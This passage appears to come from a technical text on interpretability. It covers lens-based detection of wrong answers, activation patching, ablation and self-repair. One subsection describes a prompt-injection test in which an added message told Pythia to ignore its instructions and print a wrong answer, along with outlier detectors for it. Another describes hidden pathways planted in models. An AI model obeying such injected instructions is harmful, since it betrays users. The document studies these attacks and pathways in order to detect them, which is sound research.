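A researcher can give a classifier the whole trajectory instead of choosing one number in advance. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Microscope* with six models and two datasets, TriviaQA (open questions) and MMLU (multiple choice). At each layer, they recorded the entropy of the lens reading (how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary), the rank and probability of the token that the model went on to output, and whether that token was among the most likely ones. They then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether the answer was right.

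They compared it with two main alternatives. One was a random forest trained on the model's raw hidden states at the best single layer. The other was asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had answered. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | TriviaQA: logit lens | TriviaQA: hidden states | TriviaQA: asking | MMLU: logit lens | MMLU: hidden states | MMLU: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
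| Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The lens features beat the hidden states in eleven of twelve comparisons, but on plain accuracy each method won six. The setup also favoured the lens features, because their classifier used every layer, while the hidden-state classifier used one layer and only the first token of the answer. A linear probe would have been a stronger baseline, because a decision tree splits on one number at a time and is poorly suited to finding a direction spread over thousands of dimensions.

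Asking the model did almost as well as the lens in one case, Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. Tuned lenses were available for the three Llama models and gave slightly lower AUROCs than the logit lens on both datasets. A classifier trained on each layer separately can learn to compensate for a constant bias in the lens's output, so the tuned lens's correction may matter less here than it does to a person reading the top token.

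*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used only entropy. It applied the logit lens to each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, and fed the resulting 84 to 126 entropies to a small neural network. Across three models and four datasets, the network's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, and it beat six other detectors in eleven of twelve comparisons. One of the six, a trained probe on hidden states called SAPLMA, scored 0.70 to 0.83.

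In at least two of those datasets, though, the model reads right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmark instead of generating its own. High entropy may then show that a text differs from what the model would have written. A model's own mistake is usually the answer it finds most likely, so it may not produce the same signal. The most informative layers also varied, from early or middle layers for some datasets that supply a supporting passage to layers near the last for TriviaQA, so the detector can't look for errors at one fixed layer.

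### False passages in the prompt

Liu and colleagues also tested whether internal states reveal that a passage in the prompt is false. For each TriviaQA question they used a true passage, a copy in which GPT-4o had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, and an unrelated passage. Llama-3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly with no passage, 89% with the true one, 36% with the false one and 58% with the unrelated one.

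Their score measures how closely the final state at each output token resembles the parts of the passage that the model attended to most, then subtracts how much each layer's MLP changes the logit lens reading, a rough measure of how much the model relies on stored knowledge. On average over four models, the score was higher for the true passage than for the false one on 79% of questions. The confidence that the models reported when asked was higher for the true passage on only about 20%.

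That 20% probably understates how well asking the model for its confidence works. Only a strictly higher confidence counted as a success, so a model that answered "90" both times failed. Such ties may well explain why the figure is so far below half. When the alternative was an unrelated passage, asking before the model had answered succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the internal score. The test also compares two passages for the same question. A user with only one passage would need a threshold that works across questions, which is harder to find.

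### Detecting prompt injections

The detectors above were trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Belrose and colleagues tried a method that needs no examples of failure. They gave Pythia 12B nine few-shot tasks, with and without an added message telling the model to ignore its other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the tuned lens's probability for each answer option at every layer.

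They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to trajectories from normal prompts only, so the detectors couldn't learn what this attack looks like. As a baseline, they measured how far the middle layer's hidden state was from its usual range. The table shows the AUROCs. For the tuned lens, it uses the better of the two detectors on each task.

| Task | Tuned-lens trajectory | Middle-layer distance | Accuracy, normal → injected |
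|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

Detection from trajectories is perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks and much weaker on the other four. The middle-layer distance does as well or better on all of them except ARC-Challenge, and it doesn't require decoding any predictions. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the trajectory covers many layers in little detail and the distance covers one layer in full.

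These results are about detecting unusual prompts, not wrong answers. On SciQ, the model still answered 63% of the injected questions correctly, but the test counts all of those as attacks to detect, and it counts the model's ordinary mistakes on normal prompts as normal. The test also included no harmless instructions, such as one to print the right answer, so a detector could score perfectly by reacting to any added instruction.

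When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. If 1% of prompts contain an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks but flags 10% of normal prompts, only about 8% of its alarms are real.

### Miscounted letters

Some errors occur without a misleading prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on counting how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer is 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy is close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" for almost every word, while Llama-3.2-3B gives each of the three answers about equally often.

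The study trained linear probes to recover the count from the model's states. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, including on questions that the model got wrong. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information is apparently lost between the two positions.

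No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes can't have memorised the answers. But each probe learned to count one letter from labelled examples. Its success shows that a state contains enough information about the spelling to work out the count, but doesn't show that the model had computed it. For rare letters, the probes may have had to do little more than tell zero from one.

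To find where the model comes to favor a wrong count, the study applied the logit lens to wrong answers and tracked how much more probable the model's answer was than the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points at the second-to-last MLP, 9 at the last layer's attention heads and 8 at its MLP. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Larger and instruction-tuned versions showed a similar pattern. The study describes this late growth as suppression of the right answer.

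But a growing gap doesn't have to mean suppression. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 0.10 and the right answer, "2", a probability of 0.08 before the last layer, and the last layer raises them to 0.50 and 0.40. The gap grows from 2 to 10 points, although the right answer is five times as likely as before and the ratio between the two hasn't changed. The study also selected only wrong answers, so the gap has to end above zero. And in a model that nearly always answers "1", the same late increase in "1" would help whenever the right count is one, so "a default answer" may describe the pattern better than "suppression".

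Activation patching gives the claim limited support. The study patched states between prompts with different words or letters and measured the recovery. No single head carried the count to the end of the prompt. One head in Qwen2.5-3B, which the study places in the last layer, had a consistently negative effect of 10% to 15%, so restoring its output made the right count less likely. That fits the lens reading for late attention, but not for the late MLPs, which matter most in Llama. The patching also used only prompts where the model already leaned towards the right count. A more direct test would be to remove the late MLPs on questions the model gets wrong and see whether it then counts correctly.

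Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, made a stronger case for factual questions. They checked whether, in the middle layers, the first token of the right answer outranked up to eight alternatives of the same kind, such as other cities for a birthplace. It did in a substantial share of failures, whether they used the logit lens, a translator fitted to the final state or a trained probe with a randomised control. They then raised the final state's support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. This put the token first in most failures in most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong. Both the check and the intervention require knowing the right answer, so neither can be used to detect errors when the answer is unknown.

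Ruscio and Thompson also report a mistake in an earlier version of their work that could affect any study of late changes. Common software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and they had normalised it again. As a result, the top token matched the model's output on only 16% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. This kind of error can look like a sudden change in the prediction at the last layer. Comparing the last lens reading with the model's output is enough to catch it.

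### What the trajectory adds to final-layer confidence

A lens is worth using to detect wrong answers only if it does so better than the final layer's confidence. Liu and colleagues compared a classifier that used only final-layer features with one that used only features from earlier layers. The one using earlier layers had a higher AUROC in all six models. But when the classifier used every layer, the most important features were the final layer's entropy and the probability of the output token, followed by features from roughly the last five layers.

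These two results are compatible because the inner layers include the second-to-last, which contains much of the same confidence signal, and they supply dozens of times as many measurements. Single early layers also predicted correctness about as well as late ones, which is harder to explain as a copy of the final confidence. An early layer might instead show that the question is about an obscure subject on which the model often fails. That would be a useful warning that the question is hard, but it would not be a trace of the error itself.

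Yang and colleagues found a larger advantage over simple measures of the output. Perplexity scored 0.53 to 0.75 and average output entropy 0.59 to 0.74, compared with 0.81 to 0.94 for the trajectory. But the trajectory detector was trained on thousands of labelled answers from the same dataset, while perplexity and entropy require no training. A fairer test would train a classifier on final-layer confidence and a good hidden-state probe, then add the trajectory and measure the improvement on a task not used to train any of them.

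For in-context errors, that new task should include false demonstrations, which none of these detectors were tested on. Much of what they detect is low confidence, but a misleading prompt can make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the one-sided prompts did with Pythia-1B. A detector that relies on low confidence could easily miss such an error.

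## Does the layer where the answer changes cause the error?

The layer where the answer changes often contributes very little to the error. A lens reading reflects the combined output of all the layers so far, and the answer changes at the layer where that total starts to favour the wrong answer. Most of the shift may have come from earlier layers.

Suppose the margin is +3.0 after layer 10, and the last four layers change it as follows. The example again leaves out normalisation.

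| Layer | Change in margin | Margin after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| 13 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 14 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The ranking flips at layer 14, but that layer supplied only 0.2 of the total fall of 3.2, or about 6%. Cancelling its contribution would only produce a tie, whereas cancelling the contribution of layer 11, 12 or 13 would leave the right answer ahead by 0.8, provided the other layers' contributions stayed the same.

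### Arrival, conversion and crossover

It is easy to confuse three places when looking at a single curve:

- Arrival is where the misleading information reaches the answer position, usually the last token of the prompt.
- Conversion is where the model turns that information into a preference for the wrong token.
- Crossover is where the wrong token overtakes the right one.

In the table, conversion runs from layer 11 to layer 14, and the crossover is at layer 14. The margins don't show when information about the false labels arrived. Attention heads might have brought it in at layer 8, in a form that affected neither label's logit. The sycophancy experiments on Llama-3.1-8B found a similar gap of about five layers.

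Changing the model at any of these places might correct the answer, so "the cause" is unclear without a comparison. For false demonstrations, the obvious comparison is with true ones. A layer contributes to the error if replacing its output with the output it would have had under true demonstrations moves the answer back towards the right one.

Some of the computation also happens at the demonstrations, before information reaches the last position. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, traced this computation in Llama 3 and Falcon models, mostly with four demonstrations per prompt. Over roughly the first 28 layers of the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the token just before each label, such as a colon, comes to represent the meaning of the preceding text. Attention heads then copy this representation into the label token. Finally,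 heads at the last position copy information from the label tokens whose stored text resembles the test item.

Cho and colleagues also gave some texts the wrong label. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states at the colon could still partly recover the text's true class from the label token, and another classifier recovered the label itself. Almost the same number of heads did the copying for right and wrong labels. The model therefore seems to link a favourable review to "negative" about as easily as to "positive".

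A lens at the last position doesn't show this joining. Moving the lens to the label tokens wouldn't help much, because the next token there is usually a line break or the start of another demonstration. Cho and colleagues found that disabling the proposed steps badly damaged in-context learning, which supports the account, but they also found other routes that bypass these steps.

### The logit lens as a lesion

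The logit lens is a kind of intervention, since it skips every later layer. If the reading after layer 10 is right and the final answer is wrong, the later layers together must have changed the answer. Removing GPT-J's late layers, as described earlier, was the same kind of intervention.

This is evidence about the late layers as a group, but not about which of them matters. The fall of 3.2 in the example could come from one layer that subtracts 6.0 and three that together add back 2.8. The evidence also doesn't show how the intact model behaves, because in normal use each late layer responds to what the previous ones have written. The lens still needs the controls discussed earlier.

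Only the logit lens lets us conclude directly that the later layers changed the answer. The tuned lens replaces those layers with an affine map trained to imitate them, so a change between two of its readings can come from the map.

### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues ran two tests of whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. Causal basis extraction starts by searching for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changes the lens's output most. It then searches for the most influential direction at right angles to that one, and so on. To remove a direction $v$ from a state $h$, the procedure sets the state's component along $v$ to its average value over the data. If $r(h,v)$ is the altered state, the influence of $v$ on a function $f$ is

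$$\sigma(v;f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

Here $f$ can be either the lens or the rest of the model. Belrose and colleagues used the lens to find the directions, then removed them from the model's states, ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The match was looser for directions that barely affected the lens, all of which still changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

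A direction could still affect the lens and the model in different ways, for example by making "dog" more likely in one and less likely in the other. The second test, stimulus-response alignment, checks for this. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the state's components along them with components from another text. The stimulus $S$ is the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities, and the response $R$ is the change in the model's. Their alignment is

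$$\frac{\langle S,R\rangle_w}{\|S\|_w\,\|R\|_w},$$

where the weights $w$ are the model's original probabilities, so that rare tokens count for little. A value of 1 means that the two outputs changed in the same direction, and −1 that they changed in opposite directions. In Pythia-160M, alignment was higher in later layers, as one would expect with fewer layers left to alter the effect. It was also somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

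These results make it more credible that the tuned lens reads features the model uses, but they don't show that a crossover layer causes the error. A direction may be influential at layer 18 because layer 5 wrote it and layer 20 will use it. Removing it after any layer in between could have much the same effect, so layers that didn't help create it would also pass the test. Both tests also average over many tokens of general text, whereas a crossover depends on how the various contributions combine on one prompt. False demonstrations may also lead later layers to use the same directions differently.

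Another way to test a lens is to run it backwards to steer the model. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) raised the lens score of a word such as "yoga" or "coffee", converted the edited scores back into a residual-stream state, and let the model continue. They used ten topics and 210 open-ended prompts, and counted a success if the word appeared in the generated text. At edit strengths that left the text about as coherent as usual, steering with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and with the tuned lens about 60%.

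In most comparisons, both lenses did better than probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a state into many separate features). Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than either lens. The test also favoured the lenses because each topic was a word or short phrase that the unembedding covers.

Successful steering shows that adding a direction can make the model produce a word, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces the word that way. Pushing the hidden state hard towards "negative" after layer 14 would probably make the model answer "negative" even if layer 14 had contributed nothing to the original error.

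### What direct logit attribution misses

The table of margin changes is a simple case of direct logit attribution. This method measures a component's direct effect, which is the change in the logits if every other component kept its original output. The component's total effect also includes the effect of any resulting changes in later components' outputs.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared layers' direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. The two measures correlated little except in late layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so attribution would assign them little importance even when the answer depended on them.

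In the earlier example of reversed labels, the answer depends on both the review's sentiment and the labelling rule. A head that writes only the rule might receive an attribution of zero, because the rule alone favours neither label. But if a later MLP needs the rule to produce "negative", the head is still essential to the error.

Attribution can also credit a component for output that later layers erase. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that six of the eight attention heads in one layer of a four-layer model together removed about 91% of what a head two layers earlier had written. When the researchers hid the early head's output from those six heads, most of the erasure in that layer stopped, so the heads were responding to that output.

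Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which attribution overstated the early head's role. One ended with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". The early head's attribution score favoured "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed the same when the head received unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the prompt to choose between them. They studied only one head in one small model, but their advice to use prompts with different right answers and check attribution with patching applies directly to in-context errors.

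Later layers also reduce the leading answer's logit in ordinary use. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lowered the logit of the most likely token, and that this effect was smaller when the researchers removed the attention layer that had promoted the token. A late MLP that lowers the right answer's logit after false demonstrations may therefore be doing what it often does to a leading token. Checking this requires comparing the layer's effect under false demonstrations with its effect under true ones.

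More recent work suggests that partial erasure is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven families of open models. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's output tends to point partly against the output of the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. GPT-2 and Phi don't have this pattern. Scaling one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion, so the next layer was responding to it.

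These corrections are most frequent at numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the colon is among the tokens with the most corrections, and a few-shot prompt often ends with a colon. The next layer may therefore partly cancel a move towards the wrong label. The definition of the crossover partly guards against this by requiring the wrong answer to stay ahead. The cosine similarity covers the whole vector, though, so it doesn't show how much of the cancellation affects the labels' logits.

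Attribution can identify a group of components that matters without reliably showing which individual members matter most. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) ranked attention heads by how much they wrote towards the right answer when the model had to infer it from a passage in a long text. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching. But disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by this method in Qwen3-8B cut the model's score for overlap with the right answers from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads never took it below 0.358.

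### Ablation and self-repair

Ablation measures the total effect, because the later layers respond to the change. The result depends on what replaces the component's output. Replacing it with zeros can create an unnatural state. Mean ablation uses the component's average output, so it keeps whatever the component does on every prompt. Resampling ablation uses an output the component really produced on another prompt, but a single replacement adds noise, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15 other prompts.

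When the demonstrations are one-sided, the average used for mean ablation has to come from prompts with balanced labels. If every prompt labels all its examples "cat" and a head always adds 1.0 to the logit of "cat", its average output over these prompts also adds 1.0. Mean ablation would then leave the bias unchanged, and the head would wrongly appear not to cause it.

The larger problem is self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. When McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the same answer's logit, and late MLPs, which usually lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, can't explain the compensation because the model was trained without it.

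Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that self-repair also occurs when only one attention head is missing. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

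The amount of repair varied greatly between heads, and from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads didn't seem to be repaired this way, but they didn't test this systematically. If they're right, ablation would be more trustworthy for heads that copy false labels.

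Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the vector became shorter on 100% of tokens with zeroing, 99% with mean ablation and 91% with resampling. If the vector becomes 2% shorter, normalisation alone raises a logit of 10 by about 0.2.

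This effect matters less for margins, because rescaling alone can't change which of two labels has the higher logit. Someone who tracks only the right answer's logit could mistake the rescaling for a recovery.

Because of self-repair, a failed ablation is only weak evidence that a head didn't cause the error. If removing the head leaves the answer wrong, the head may still have produced the error in the intact model, and other heads may have taken over once it was removed. This may have happened in Pythia-1B. One can test for this by removing the head while holding all later components at their original outputs. If the margin improves only when those components are held fixed, the head contributes to the error, but the rest of the model can produce the error without it.

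### Patching in both directions

Activation patching gives more control because the researcher chooses what differs between the two prompts. To study false demonstrations, the researcher can use the same demonstration texts and test item in both prompts and change only the labels. Any effect of a patch then has to come from the difference in labels.

How the second prompt is created can change the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens produced a clear peak in the MLPs' importance around layer 16. Replacing the subject with another of the same kind, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, produced a peak only a half to a fifth as high, depending on how many layers they patched together. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement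 because noise can put the model in states that disrupt its normal mechanisms. Swapping labels is a replacement of this kind, as long as the labels have the same number of tokens.

They also recommend measuring the logit difference instead of the probability, partly because probability can miss components that make the answer worse. With margins in place of probabilities, the recovery measure from the one-sided prompts becomes

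$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{false}}}{m_{\text{true}} - m_{\text{false}}}.$$

Suppose that under true demonstrations the four layers in the opening example add nothing to the margin, so it ends at +3.0. Replacing layer 11's output with its output from that run raises the margin from −0.2 to +0.8, which recovers 31% of the difference. Doing the same for layer 14 recovers 6%.

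A researcher can also patch the other way, by copying a component's output from the false run into the true one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the two directions test different things. Copying from the true run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying from the false run tests whether its normal output is necessary to maintain it. The results differ when two heads work together:

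| How the heads produce the error | Restore one head in the false run | Corrupt one head in the true run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |
| Both heads are needed | Answer becomes right | Answer stays right |

Researchers who only tried to restore the answer would miss both heads in the first case. The copying of false labels may well be redundant in this way, since several heads can copy the same word.

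Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that an output from layer 13 of the true run reflects all of layers 1 to 12 of that run. If patching that output into the false run corrects the answer, the error may have originated in any of those layers. Path patching narrows this down by letting a patch affect only one later component. For example, it can give one head the label-token input from the true run while every other component still receives the input from the false run.

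*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the logit lens and then patching to study another error caused by the prompt, in which a model uses a word it was told not to use. The logit lens shows the word's probability rising in late layers, where failures diverge from successes. The study treats this evidence as correlational. It then patches 250 prompts layer by layer, using both the whole state and the attention output from runs without the instruction. The attention patches are more informative about late layers, because copying the whole state near the end largely copies the answer. The study also confirms that patching nothing reproduces the original probability, which is an easy way to catch software errors.

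### Right answers by the wrong route

A successful patch can still mislead if it activates a mechanism that the model never uses on real prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily interventions create unnatural states. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the circle, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from its center. Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also trigger a hidden pathway that happens to give the expected answer.

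Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They added hidden pathways to four models with up to 7 billion parameters and made sure the pathways stayed silent on every normal test prompt. They ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them.

Measuring how far the altered state was from its nearest natural neighbours didn't identify the successes that used a hidden pathway. On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", this measure gave an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing. The hidden-pathway successes were, if anything, closer to natural states than the other successes.

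A better test uses the later neurons. Liu and Chen restricted each one to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This measure separated the two kinds of success with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

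The risk was greatest for methods that search for an effective intervention, such as distributed alignment search, which trains a direction along which to swap information between runs. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of this method's successes relied mainly on them.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed the same warning sign. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. Swapping a component's whole output between matched prompts is therefore safer for studying in-context errors than training a direction until it corrects the answer. The swapped output can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the other prompt's activations, so the neuron check remains useful.

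### From a curve to a causal claim

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that strong evidence for a circuit combines several results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. When the behaviour is an error, ablation should remove the error.

Suppose a lens curve suggests that five heads in layers 11 to 13 cause a wrong answer by copying a false label to the last position. The following steps test that diagnosis, starting with the one that takes the least work.

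1. Plot the margin under true and false demonstrations, using the same test items and equal numbers from each class. Check that the last lens reading matches the model's output. If the two curves separate only after layer 13, the heads aren't adding the false label to the prediction where the diagnosis places it.

2. Divide the difference between the final margins among the layers. If layers 11 to 13 account for little of it, or the next layers cancel most of what they add, the diagnosis has the wrong conversion layers.

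3. Copy the whole state at the last position from the true run into the false run, one layer at a time. After layer 10, the copy should leave the answer wrong, because the heads can still fetch the false label. After layer 13, it should correct the answer. If the copy after layer 10 already corrects it, the misleading information arrived earlier. If the copy after layer 13 fails, later layers can bring in enough of it by themselves.

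4. Swap only the outputs of the five heads, in both directions. If neither swap moves the margin more than swapping five random heads from the same layers, these heads aren't special.

5. Ablate the five heads together, using outputs from prompts with balanced labels. If the answer stays wrong, repeat the ablation with all later components held at their original outputs. No improvement even then means that the heads don't contribute directly to the wrong answer. An improvement only in the second run means that other components can also produce the error, and the claim has to include them.

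6. Use path patching to give the five heads the true label tokens while everything else still receives the false ones. If the answer doesn't improve, the heads aren't getting the error from the labels. If it improves but the gain disappears when the later neurons are restricted to their natural ranges, the patch may have worked through a route the model doesn't normally use.

7. Repeat the ablation on new datasets and prompt formats, with both true and false demonstrations. If the benefit disappears, the diagnosis applies only to the original prompts. If accuracy falls just as much under true demonstrations as it rises under false ones, the heads do general work that the model needs. The five heads in GPT-J did fairly well on this last test, since removing them narrowed the average accuracy gap on new datasets at little cost under true demonstrations. That supports calling them a cause of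 the error, but most of the gap remained without them.
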